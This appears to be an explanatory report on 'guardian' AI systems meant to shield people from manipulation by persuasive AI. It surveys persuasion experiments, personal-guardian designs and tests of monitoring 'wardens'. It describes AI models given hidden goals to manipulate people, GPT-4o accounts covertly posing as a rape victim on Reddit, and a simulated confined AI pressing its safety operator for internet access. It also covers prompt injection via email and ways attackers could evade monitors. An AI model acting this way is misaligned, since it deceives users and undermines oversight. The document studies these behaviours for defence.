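# Guardian AI: protecting minds from manipulation, and the protector's own power to manipulate

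## Manipulation by AI and the idea of a guardian

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to protect people's beliefs and choices from manipulation. The idea comes from the worry that chatbots and similar systems may become so good at changing minds that people cannot resist them unaided. A spam filter is a simple precursor, since it scans messages before the recipient sees them and hides some of them. A guardian AI would do something similar for influence in general, including influence from a well-informed conversation partner the recipient has come to like.

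Whether anyone needs a guardian AI depends on how persuasive AI systems are, which researchers have studied in unusually large experiments since 2025. It also depends on what counts as manipulation, because few people want protection from good arguments.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as the general term for influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats and other irresistible incentives. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that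 plants a false belief, but not all manipulation does this. For example, a salesman can manipulate a widow by playing on her loneliness without telling her anything untrue.

The boundary is disputed, and El-Sayed and colleagues themselves call it hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames the client's body. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. For now, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons.

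### Why people might need help

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, Barnes (2021) used an imagined test to describe what she called highly competent persuasion. Someone from a present-day industrialised society is thoroughly warned that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce realistic fake videos and images, and that it may be lying to them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information and would still turn to it first over the next few days.

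The AI can pass without instilling any particular belief, but it has to win enough trust that the person comes back before the effect wears off. Each visit can then renew that trust.

Barnes doubted that such an AI was close, mainly for an evolutionary reason. Human ancestors lived among other people who stood to gain by fooling them, so natural selection probably favoured both skill at manipulating others and resistance to manipulation. There should therefore be few easy ways to make a person do something important after a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust. The record of deliberate attempts fits this fairly well. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, and MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, achieved little (though Barnes suspected that its staff ran it badly). She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become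 technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called her numbers very made up.

The argument covers only brief contact with untrusted parties. Friends and spouses move people's opinions much further, as Barnes points out, and the scarcity of personal attention has kept anyone from exploiting this on a large scale. An AI can give a person as much attention as they will accept. Barnes therefore thought two milder cases more likely, at 30% each. One is a companion bot that a user bonds with over some months, and that then has about as much influence as a charismatic and opinionated partner. The other is an assistant that proves so reliable on everyday matters, where the user can check it, that the user also believes it on matters where they can't.

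There is also some evidence that people resist persuasion less when they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that a machine's position is fixed, so there is little point in arguing with it. The effect might well be smaller on questions people care about more than when to exercise. Still, the finding complicates the evolutionary argument, because arguing back is plausibly one of the defences that evolution gave us.

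### How persuasive AI systems are now

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, set 19 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers then compared their final opinions with those of a control group. The paper and the University of Oxford's announcement of its publication in *Science*, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), both report nearly 77,000 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports more than 42,000 people, which suggests that many took part more than once.

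The average shift was between nine and ten points. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a short written message from the same model did. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

Tailoring messages to the individual, the focus of much earlier worry, added less than half a point in this experiment. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour once it has learned to predict text, had a far larger effect. It raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, compared with as much as 27% for a well-chosen prompt. In one method, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift the person furthest, and the system sent that one. This lifted a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a would-be manipulator may not need a leading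 laboratory's resources.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. The most persuasive prompt told models to argue with facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The false claims do not seem to explain the gains, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models that have to supply many facts run out of true ones.

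A second team, with several of the same members, then tested whether AI could beat people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and offered the strongest performers up to £1,000. The recruits and the best available models argued with strangers in text chats.

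| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers did. Out of a £1 bonus, AI raised about 21 pence more than a neutral chat, and canvassers raised about 7 pence more than the neutral chat.

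The models' advantage over coached debaters came from the length and speed of their replies. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the advantage fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was false.

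If superhuman persuasion means changing beliefs or choices more reliably than the most persuasive humans can, AI has it in short text conversations between strangers, at least against the humans in this study. This result is well short of Barnes's test. Both Hackenburg experiments measured how far people moved on one issue, and neither measured whether people came to trust the AI above their other sources. The effects also fade. After five to ten months, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had become too small to detect.

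Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include mass appeal, relationship-building and the invention of ideologies, and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. This rests largely on how little AI persuasion people have found outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters answered the campaign's chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed with it for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Simon likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans spent the most on AI-generated advertisements and then fell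 short of their polls, but this seems weaker evidence, because the experiments found conversation potent and advertisements are not conversations.

In a field experiment that points the other way, researchers in Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. By Linch's account, the model did better than 98% of real users. It also posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Forum members had already given their attention, which campaigns struggle to get. A companion or assistant that someone opens every day also has that person's attention, so the attention bottleneck is little reassurance in the cases Barnes thought more likely.

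*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation specifically, rather than persuasion in general, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations covered public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they let it choose its method but told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This is a problem for any protector that works by counting those techniques, because the conversation with the most of them may not be the most harmful.

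### What a guardian could do

Suppose a chatbot befriends a retired man over several weeks and then starts recommending an investment. A guardian AI might have any of four powers in this situation.

The guardian could warn him and leave the rest to him. A guardian that can only warn is an advisory guardian. Its warning would have to be better than a label identifying a message as coming from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 study that such labels have not so far made messages less persuasive, and Tomaino's participants became easier to persuade when they believed that a message came from an AI.

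It could rank his mail so that the investment pitch appears below his other messages, or summarise the pitch in two plain sentences without the flattery. He could still find the original if he looked.

It could withhold the message, which makes it a blocking guardian. A false alarm does more harm here, because he can ignore a mistaken warning about an honest adviser but cannot overrule a decision he never learns about.

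A guardian could also act against the sender, by closing the chatbot's account or having its operator fined. This would protect people who have no guardian of their own, but it requires authority over others. Some of that authority already exists in law. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, bans certain manipulative techniques when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Barnes's list of remedies covers much of this range: disclaimers on manipulative systems, software that individuals use to filter what they read, and society-wide bans.

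There are two main proposals for who should hold these powers. A personal guardian serves one person by screening what reaches them, and researchers have begun to test protectors of roughly this kind. A central guardian is a single system that enforces protection for everyone.

Either would have to know the protected person fairly well, because what counts as exploiting a weakness depends on the person's weaknesses. It would need the person's trust, or the person wouldn't read its warnings. To do more than warn, it would also need some control over what the person sees. A manipulator would want the same knowledge, trust and control. Knowledge may be the least useful of the three in a single conversation, since tailoring added little in the 2025 experiment, but the models there worked from a short profile rather than years of someone's correspondence.

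One of the remedies in Barnes's essay is AI that filters a person's reading for manipulation. It resembles one of the threats she describes, an assistant bot whose user has learned to rely on it and now reads the news mainly in its personalised summaries. Either one would look to its user like a helpful program that decides what is worth reading, and the user would have no easy way to tell which it was.

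## A protective AI for each person

The simplest personal guardian is a filter, like the one Barnes suggested for manipulative reading material. In the most pessimistic scenario in *Risks from AI persuasion*, set ten years ahead, a short video might be able to hijack someone's mind, so people would need such filters to stay sane.

The Next Web's *We need an 'AI sidekick' to fight malicious AI* (2019) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called for "an antivirus for the brain" in an interview with the magazine *Wired*. Harari gives his reason in a conversation with the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, which appears in ServiceSpace's transcript *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*. He defines hacking a human being as understanding what is going on in that person's body, brain and mind. He thinks corporations and governments now have technology for this that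 nobody had in the nineteenth or twentieth century.

A guardian AI is only partly comparable to antivirus software. Antivirus software can often recognise a malicious file by matching it against known ones, but a manipulative message may contain only ordinary sentences. "You can trust me" is harmless from a sister but alarming from a chatbot that has just brought up an investment. A guardian therefore has to know something about the person and who is talking to them, and the more complete designs differ mainly in how they learn this.

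### Agents that choose what a person sees

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok fill their feeds largely by predicting what each user will click on or linger over. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) wants to replace these systems with "Attention Guardians", AI agents that work for the user. Platforms infer what a video is about largely from who watches it, so they need records of how millions of people behave. A language model can examine the video itself and learn what someone values by talking to them. Because it doesn't need those records, it doesn't have to belong to the company that keeps them.

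Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, describe how such an agent would work. It keeps a description of the user's preferences and of relevant social values, which the user can read and correct. It also records what it has shown them, so that it can detect when the feed has been mostly about one theme for a week. It collects candidate items from a platform or by browsing the web, and a language model then uses the description and the record to rank them.

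The agent would try to satisfy each person's considered preferences, which Lazar and colleagues define as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Clicks are poor evidence of these preferences, since many people who dislike angry posts still open them.

Lazar and colleagues list four remaining problems, none of which they think prohibitive: finding material without a platform's central store of data, running the system efficiently, modelling preferences robustly, and resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model obeys them. It looks like the worst of the four for a guardian, which has to read hostile text constantly. There is also a commercial obstacle, since Lazar expects the big platforms to stop such agents from browsing on a user's behalf.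 Engineers have nevertheless taken up the idea. *AgentRecommender* (2026) uses language-model agents to give people a user-side recommender that they can customise.

A better feed would do little to protect someone whose manipulator is an AI companion they talk to every evening. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, share Barnes's view that relationships influence people far more than brief messages do, and that AI companions can provide those relationships cheaply. They add that people are more likely to adopt a view when doing so will please someone they admire. The companion may pose as a human, or a person may knowingly befriend an AI whose provider later gets a new owner, who may quietly repurpose it.

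Screening messages from strangers would miss that last case, because the person started using the companion long before anything was wrong with it. Lazar and Cuéllar propose a "shield", an agent that monitors someone's conversations with companions in private and advises them if it detects anything wrong. They admit nobody yet knows how well companions can manipulate people, though early evidence suggests that users become extremely attached to them.

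### Forethought's guardian angels

The research organisation Forethought describes an always-on guardian in *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note it calls rough. The system would sit on top of a person's email, chat, documents and phone, and watch what the person is about to do.

The system first gathers context: recent typing and conversations, changes to documents, the recipients of a message and the user's relationship with them, time pressure in the calendar, and earlier commitments. As much of this as possible stays on the user's device.

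Risk detectors then check for common mistakes and for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset, and so may not be fit to make a decision. The detectors for mistakes are classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), and they cover areas such as finance, law, ethics, privacy and relationships.

The system's response depends on how serious the problem seems. It may do nothing, show a faint visual cue that the user can expand, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. It may also alert a trusted outsider if the user has chosen this option. Alongside a warning, it offers easy alternatives, such as rewriting the message, putting off the decision or getting a second opinion. It is an advisory guardian in this report's terms, because the user can always carry on.

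All of this aims at what users will endorse later, even where that conflicts with their immediate impulses. Forethought's fullest account of how a system could learn this is in a companion sketch for a recommender system, which would ask users to rate items a few days after seeing them, interview them occasionally, and check these answers against what they are drawn to. Forethought admits that people may be poor judges of what they got out of something, and that such data may be hard to collect.

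Suppose the retired man whose chatbot friend recommends an investment has this guardian. It would probably step in when he opened his banking app, having noticed a large payment to a new recipient and signs of haste. That timing is good for catching fraud but poor for catching influence that never leads to a distinct risky act, such as a slow change in his politics. Forethought's examples of pitfalls do not include manipulation.

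Forethought sees nothing infeasible in the design, but it expects building the system to be a major software project and thinks people will tolerate it only if it is very reliable. One of its suggested first steps is a plug-in that flags heated emails before they are sent. It also warns of similar tools, "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A program that detects when someone is tired can suggest waiting until morning, but it can also use that moment to sell them something.

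### Gwern's guardian angels

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, repeatedly tried to phone his great-aunt and always found her voicemail full. She kept it full on purpose, because there were so many phone scams that she no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls, and she screened everything through her daughter. In *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025; last revised June 2026), he asks why he should expect to do any better himself in a few years. He proposes, roughly, an AI that would screen things for him as the daughter does for her mother, and he also wants it to make him a hundred times more productive as a writer.

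He argues that today's chatbots are inadequate, partly because they have one personality for everybody and partly because they do not learn. Their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, stay fixed while people use them, so an hour spent correcting a model is mostly wasted.

Gwern would start with a model pretrained on the most diverse text possible, so that no stock assistant personality interferes. He would then train it on everything available about one person, including emails, chat logs and past sessions, using the usual language-model task of predicting the next piece of text. He reasons that a model cannot predict well what someone will write without learning what that person values.

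This training continues for as long as the person uses the model, through a technique called dynamic evaluation, which adjusts the model's weights as new text comes in. Dynamic evaluation takes more than three times the computation of ordinary use, because calculating an adjustment takes about twice as much computation as making a prediction. The model also trains again on a little old data so that it keeps the skills it already has.

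When the guardian is unsure what its owner would want, it asks. It could measure its uncertainty by comparing the answers of several separately trained versions of itself. It then trains on the owner's answer so that it doesn't have to ask the same question again. It should ask often at first, and eventually only a few hard questions a day. Gwern considers a guardian that never asks either badly calibrated or incompetent. He also treats the time an owner spends with a guardian as a drawback, whereas the makers of a companion app have strong reasons to increase it.

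He likens the arrangement to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal setting in which a human knows the goal and a machine has to learn it, partly by consulting the human. Learners corrected in this way have mathematical bounds on their regret, the total amount by which they fall short of the best available policy. Those bounds assume the human's corrections are right, which is a problem for a guardian. If it asks the retired man about the chatbot, he will say that the chatbot is his friend. A model that trains continually on his messages will also learn to write like someone who is fond of the chatbot.

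Gwern sets out three principles. A guardian must enhance its owner, not replace them. It must respect the owner's "mental sovereignty", so its makers may not design it to steer the owner in any direction that does not come from the owner, whether for the sake of social harmony or someone's terms of service. It should also help with self-actualisation, the development of the owner's ideals, morals and personality, because faithfully modelling half-formed preferences would only lead to mediocrity. The sovereignty principle conflicts with the approach of Lazar and colleagues, whose agents would consider social values as well as the user's own.

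He also expects his guardian to resist prompt injection better than chatbots do. A chatbot has to serve anyone for any purpose, so almost any instruction could be legitimate for some user. If an email contains an instruction to send all the user's passwords to an address in Russia, the chatbot may comply. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with real powers uses them for someone who has none. A model trained to be one particular person, with no reason to send passwords to Russia, should find the instruction odd, as that person would.

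Gwern presents this as speculation, and one reader raised an objection that seems strong. Attackers would stop giving the model orders and instead tailor their messages to the personality it was trained to have. A message could pose as new information about the owner's tastes, or offer to teach the model how to reflect on its preferences. On this view, the trained personality is a thin layer over a system that continues whatever text it is given, and some text will always make it depart from that personality. If so, giving the model its owner's identity would protect against crude attacks, which are common, but much less against an attacker who has studied the owner.

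There is no working example yet, but in the summer of 2026 Gwern was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own writing, including more than a million chat messages. He would look for signs that it could turn a single sentence into an essay he would publish, or answer readers' questions as he would. Success at either task would not show whether the model can recognise a manipulative message.

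### The argument for personal guardians

The argument for these designs has three premises: people cannot match AI persuaders unaided, a machine can, and a machine that serves one person will share that person's interests.

There is good evidence that people cannot match AI persuaders in short text chats between strangers, where AI moved opinions further than champion debaters did. There is much less evidence about long relationships. Protection also may not require matching the persuader. In the experiment with debaters, the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length. A guardian might therefore achieve a lot with simple measures, such as cutting each reply to about fifty words and delaying it by a minute and a half. If the result carries over, the person would still face a formidable opponent, but a familiar kind, similar to a very good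 human debater.

A guardian AI may not be able to keep up with AI persuaders. Gwern's design needs a model that the guardian's makers can retrain for each owner, and he estimates that the freely available ones are six to twelve months behind the leading companies' models. Some readers feared that personal models would fall further behind, until they had to defend against vastly cleverer systems. Gwern counts on periodic upgrades and an advantage for defenders. Lazar and Cuéllar, writing about cyberattacks, think nobody can say in advance whether AI agents will help attackers or defenders more, and the same caution seems right for manipulation. Much also depends on the attacker, since an ordinary fraudster probably uses the same freely available models as the guardian, while a leading AI company or a powerful state may have better ones.

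The premise about shared interests is the weakest. Gwern says that a guardian is allied with its owner by definition, because it has the owner's values. One reader pointed out that many human desires refer to the person who has them. If a man wants to be admired, a machine that copies his desire too literally may want admiration for itself, and a machine that copies a competitive person's desires could compete with its owner.

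The same reader objected to the promise that a guardian would produce what its owner produces, but at higher quality. Making a system cleverer than a person while keeping it faithful to that person's aims is most of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. Gwern does not claim to solve this in general. He thinks it is enough if values drift too slowly to matter within one lifetime and the guardian asks its owner whenever there is doubt.

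Manipulation makes the difficulty worse, because an exact copy of a man who would fall for the investment pitch would fall for it too. The guardian has to keep his aims and leave out his credulity, but the two are not always easy to tell apart. His readiness to trust a stranger who is kind to him could be a weakness the chatbot exploits, or part of his character he would be sorry to lose.

Emulation may also turn into flattery. One critic who had tried to fine-tune models on his own behaviour reported that they were always extremely sycophantic, and he saw no way to separate matching a person's desires from pandering to them. That is one person's experience, but *Risks from AI persuasion* argues more generally that systems trained on simple customer feedback tend to learn to tell people what they want to hear. The same critic imagined a guardian that deletes an unfinished project because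 it correctly predicts that its owner would never finish it, even though the owner still wants the project.

Forethought's delayed ratings are a partial remedy, since flattery may look worse after a few days. Another reader had reduced sycophancy a lot by telling models exactly where he wanted them to challenge him, but doubted that most people could say where they need it. A third suggested a "guardian devil" that argues against whatever its owner plans to do. Others would give up on imitation and keep the assistant, because researchers can concentrate on a single personality before someone configures it for each user. This avoids the rival twin, but it gives the assistant's maker influence over every user's guardian, which Gwern's principle of sovereignty forbids.

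A personal guardian that its owner pays for doesn't depend on advertisers, which is a real improvement on a platform's feed. But even a guardian that serves only its owner has to work out what the owner's interests are, and people often want incompatible things.

### Which wishes to protect

One of Gwern's readers raised the example of someone addicted to online sports betting, where the question is whether the guardian should find them better odds or help them stop. A model trained on their records will correctly predict that they are going to bet tonight. If it treats its predictions as a guide to what they want, it will look for better odds. Lazar and colleagues instead use the standard of what the person would choose with enough self-control, and an addict with more self-control would presumably bet less. Forethought's test of later endorsement usually gives the same answer, but the result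 depends on when the person is asked, since a gambler may endorse the whole evening on the morning after a big win.

The best evidence is probably what the gambler says on a calm day with no match on. If they ask for help stopping, a guardian that slows down their betting in the evening is following their instruction. If they say, just as calmly, that they enjoy betting and can afford it, the case for interfering is much weaker, and perhaps the guardian should find the odds for them.

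A guardian AI can protect people from some manipulation without deciding what is good for them. For example, a bookmaker might time a free bet offer to reach a gambler at one in the morning, after a heavy loss. The offer exploits a weakness whether or not the gambler wants to quit, so the guardian can hold it back until breakfast without judging whether the gambler should bet.

The religious case is harder. Suppose a woman asks her guardian to help her stay in her faith, and a year later she begins to doubt it. The gambler's guardian had some reason to rank one wish above the other, since one came from a calm moment and the other from a craving. This woman may have been calm and sincere both times. Her earlier request looks like a promise she wanted help keeping, but her later doubts may come from having learned more.

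What she endorses later can't settle whether the guardian should help her stay or leave, because either choice could produce the endorsement that seems to justify it. If the guardian helps her stay, she will go on living among fellow believers and may well be glad she stayed, but she may be just as glad to have left if it helps her do that instead.

Following her most recent wish is simple, and a model in continual training would tend to do so anyway, as her doubts worked their way into its weights. But then anyone who managed to change her wishes by manipulation would gain the guardian's help. Holding her to the earlier wish is worse in another way. To protect her faith the guardian would have to hide good arguments against it, when its task was only to protect her from manipulation. (A whole congregation with such guardians might also lose touch with everyone outside it.)

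The most defensible course is for the guardian to protect neither wish and look at how the doubt arose. It has nothing to block if the doubt came from reading and talks with friends. But it should tell her if the doubt came from a companion that exploited her loneliness, or if her pastor's chatbot is exploiting her fear of losing her family.

Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish agents that help people achieve their existing goals from agents that help them work out what their goals should be, and she now needs the second kind of help. Gwern's design includes a permanent log of everything that passes between owner and guardian, which the guardian could use to show her what she asked for a year ago, and why, and ask whether she still wants it. It would still be hard to judge where a doubt came from, since a year of conversation with one friend can contain both good arguments and emotional pressure.

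### Who could afford one

Gwern tells designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. He thinks a guardian is the most important technology most people will ever buy, and that economising on it is a mistake. Some of the money would pay for continual training and secure hosting. The first customers would be people such as chief executives and researchers, and cheaper versions for everyone else would come later.

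Prices should fall. Gwern cites an estimate that more efficient algorithms cut the cost of AI by about two-thirds each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a service that costs $1,000 a month today would cost about $110 in two years and $12 in four. Lazar and Cuéllar are also hopeful, and argue that citizens do not need the most powerful agents as long as sufficiently powerful ones are widely available.

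That may well be true of an agent that helps someone contest a lawsuit or follow local politics. But a guardian has opponents, whose costs also fall. The $110 guardian of 2028 would have the abilities of a 2026 model while facing 2028 persuaders. If manipulation gets harder to detect as persuaders improve, people with old or cheap guardians will be easier targets, and manipulators will have good reason to concentrate on them.

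Lack of interest is a barrier as well as price. Forethought expects that many people will not care enough to seek such tools out, and that the first users of guardian angels may be organisations in fields such as finance, law and healthcare, where mistakes are expensive. Companies could reach everyone else by giving guardians away and selling advertising, as they do with social media. Lazar and Cuéllar expect agents funded this way to harm public debate at least as much as today's platforms do, because they would probably understand their users' impulses even better.

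## What tests of AI protectors have found

Even a guardian that is cheap to run may help against a more persuasive AI. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people an advisory guardian that ran on an older and weaker model than the AI trying to manipulate them. The guardian more than halved the manipulator's success, but when the AI was honest, it also discouraged some people from making good decisions. Whether such a guardian does more good than harm therefore depends on how common manipulation is.

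### The warden experiment

Wachowiak and colleagues' guardian, which they call a warden, is a language model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI. After each message from the AI, the warden either does nothing or sends the person a private note with a risk level, a short explanation and one suggestion. The warden can't see the AI's private reasoning or block its messages. Its instructions are to step in when it sees clear manipulation, such as false urgency or guilt, or growing pressure after the person has resisted, and to leave routine requests alone.

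The 120 participants, whose average age was about 30, each made four decisions with an AI's advice. The AI was honest in two of them, picked at random, and adversarial in the other two, meaning it had a hidden goal. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions and the others had none.

| Decision | What the adversarial AI wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
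| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee but was not the best for the participant | 45 |
| File access | Access to the participant's whole home folder, to build a simple website | 39 |
| Board pitch | A bold plan, although the data favoured a safer one | 38 |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 (not statistically significant) |

The adversarial AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Manipulation doesn't account for all of the 65.4%, because some people would have chosen badly even with honest advice. The warden helped least with hiring, perhaps because comparing two candidates is a matter of judgement and pressure looks much like ordinary discussion.

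The honest AI succeeded when the participant made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. The warden lowered the honest AI's success rate by 8.6 points on average.

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 and its reliability at 3.8. They gave these ratings before the researchers explained the study, when they didn't yet know which of the warden's warnings were wrong.

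Each participant had two adversarial conversations. In one, the AI also had the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about investing and computers. This information made no reliable difference, though 120 people may be too few to detect a modest effect. Tailoring also added little in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Weaker wardens and simulated people

The researchers also ran 16,212 conversations with a language model in the person's place. In one of the 14 scenarios, a confined AI tries to get its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. In another, a senior doctor tries to get a hospital to put a board member's spouse ahead of other patients. The main comparison used seven model families, with each family's most capable model as the manipulator and its least capable as the target.

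The manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden. A weak warden, no more capable than the target, cut this to 13.5%, and a strong one, as capable as the manipulator, cut it to 10.8%, so most of the benefit came from having any warden at all. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop, achieved one of the best compromises between stopping manipulators and leaving honest AIs alone. This is encouraging for people who can't afford Gwern's $1,000 a month or would rather not send their conversations to another company.

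However, the manipulators were trying to influence their targets, not the warden, and they never saw the warden's notes. A real attacker could try thousands of messages against a popular warden and keep the ones that raised no alarm. It could also try prompt injection, since the warden has to read its messages. Neither the experiment nor the simulations included an attacker that adapted in this way, and a weak warden might do much worse against one.

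False alarms also did more harm in the simulations. The warden cut the manipulators' success by 22.3 points and the honest AIs' success by 14.8, averaged over all its versions. The models that stood in for people tended to follow the warden's advice against a manipulator much more closely than real participants did, and no single model predicted human behaviour well. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore use the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate what people would do.

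### How an honest warden steered people

In the investment task, the warden raised false alarms about an honest broker. Participants were meant to maximise their returns, and the broker advised them accordingly, but some were already inclined to limit their worst possible loss instead. The warden reinforced this caution and presented the broker's interest in expected returns as a possible sign of manipulation, which turned some of them away from the better choice.

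When the broker was dishonest, the same warden could give the opposite advice. In two conversations, one with a dishonest broker and one with an honest broker, it resisted whatever the broker recommended. It told the participant with the dishonest broker to stick to their expected-value calculations, which favoured a fund called Anchor, because the broker was pushing a different fund. In the other conversation, it warned that the honest broker kept emphasising Anchor.

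This is understandable because the warden's instructions mostly describe signs of pressure. An honest adviser who thinks someone is about to make a mistake will persist when that person resists, just as a manipulator would. In the hiring task, the warden objected when an honest AI raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant had said they preferred that candidate, which is when a good colleague would raise them. To distinguish honest advice from manipulation, the warden would have to judge whether the doubts were sound, and it would then be giving advice about hiring.

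The warden steered people even though it had no hidden goal, but the effect wasn't always harmful. In the file task, people who refused the honest AI access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as pasting in the text it needed. With the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the better plan even when the AI was honest. The average of 8.6 points therefore combines some real losses with refusals that did little harm and a few improvements.

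### When a warden does more good than harm

Half of the conversations in the experiment were adversarial. For most people the share is presumably far lower, so a warden would help them less often and harm them more often. If someone made a thousand decisions with an AI's advice, and the AI was adversarial in ten of them, a warden that performed as it did in the experiment would prevent three or four successful manipulations (35% of 10) and spoil about 85 good decisions (8.6% of 990).

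The break-even point is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are adversarial. The warden's benefit is 35.0 × *p* and its cost is 8.6 × (1 − *p*). If a successful manipulation and a spoiled good decision are equally bad, the two balance when

*p* = 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 8.6 / 43.6 ≈ 20%.

The warden helps on balance only if more than about a fifth of conversations are adversarial. With the simulation figures, that threshold rises to about 40%, or 14.8 / (22.3 + 14.8).

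But the two errors are rarely equally harmful. If a successful manipulation does *h* times as much harm as a false alarm that spoils a good decision, the benefit becomes 35.0 × *h* × *p*, and the threshold falls to 8.6 / (35.0*h* + 8.6).

| Harm of a manipulation, relative to a spoiled good decision | Threshold from the experiment | Threshold from the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 40% |
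| 5 times | 4.7% | 12% |
| 25 times | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The retired man whose chatbot friend recommends an investment might lose his savings if he is manipulated, while a false alarm might leave him in a slightly worse fund. A ratio of 100 between these harms seems reasonable, and a warden would be worth having even if only one in 400 such conversations were adversarial. For someone choosing a restaurant, the two errors are about equally trivial, and the warden would mostly be a nuisance. A sensibly designed guardian would probably watch conversations about money or passwords closely and ignore most others.

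These thresholds are rough. The 8.6-point loss comes from about 240 conversations with honest AIs, divided between people with and without a warden, so chance could easily have moved it by several points. With equal harms, the threshold would be about 10% if the true loss were 4 points and about 30% if it were 15. A better warden would also change the figures, and Wachowiak and colleagues plan to reduce false alarms by improving the instructions or training models specially for the job.

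### Other kinds of warning

Three other experiments in 2026 tested warnings that work differently. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested the simplest, a short notice with no AI monitor. The 3,208 American participants discussed a political question with an AI that was trying to change their views. Beforehand, some of them read the notice, which explained that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

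In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an AI that used a manipulative trick at ten fixed points. The tricks included flattering them, favouring one hotel over another, and claiming to have human memories. One group also saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate model detected a trick, the dog barked and showed a dismissible question about the message.

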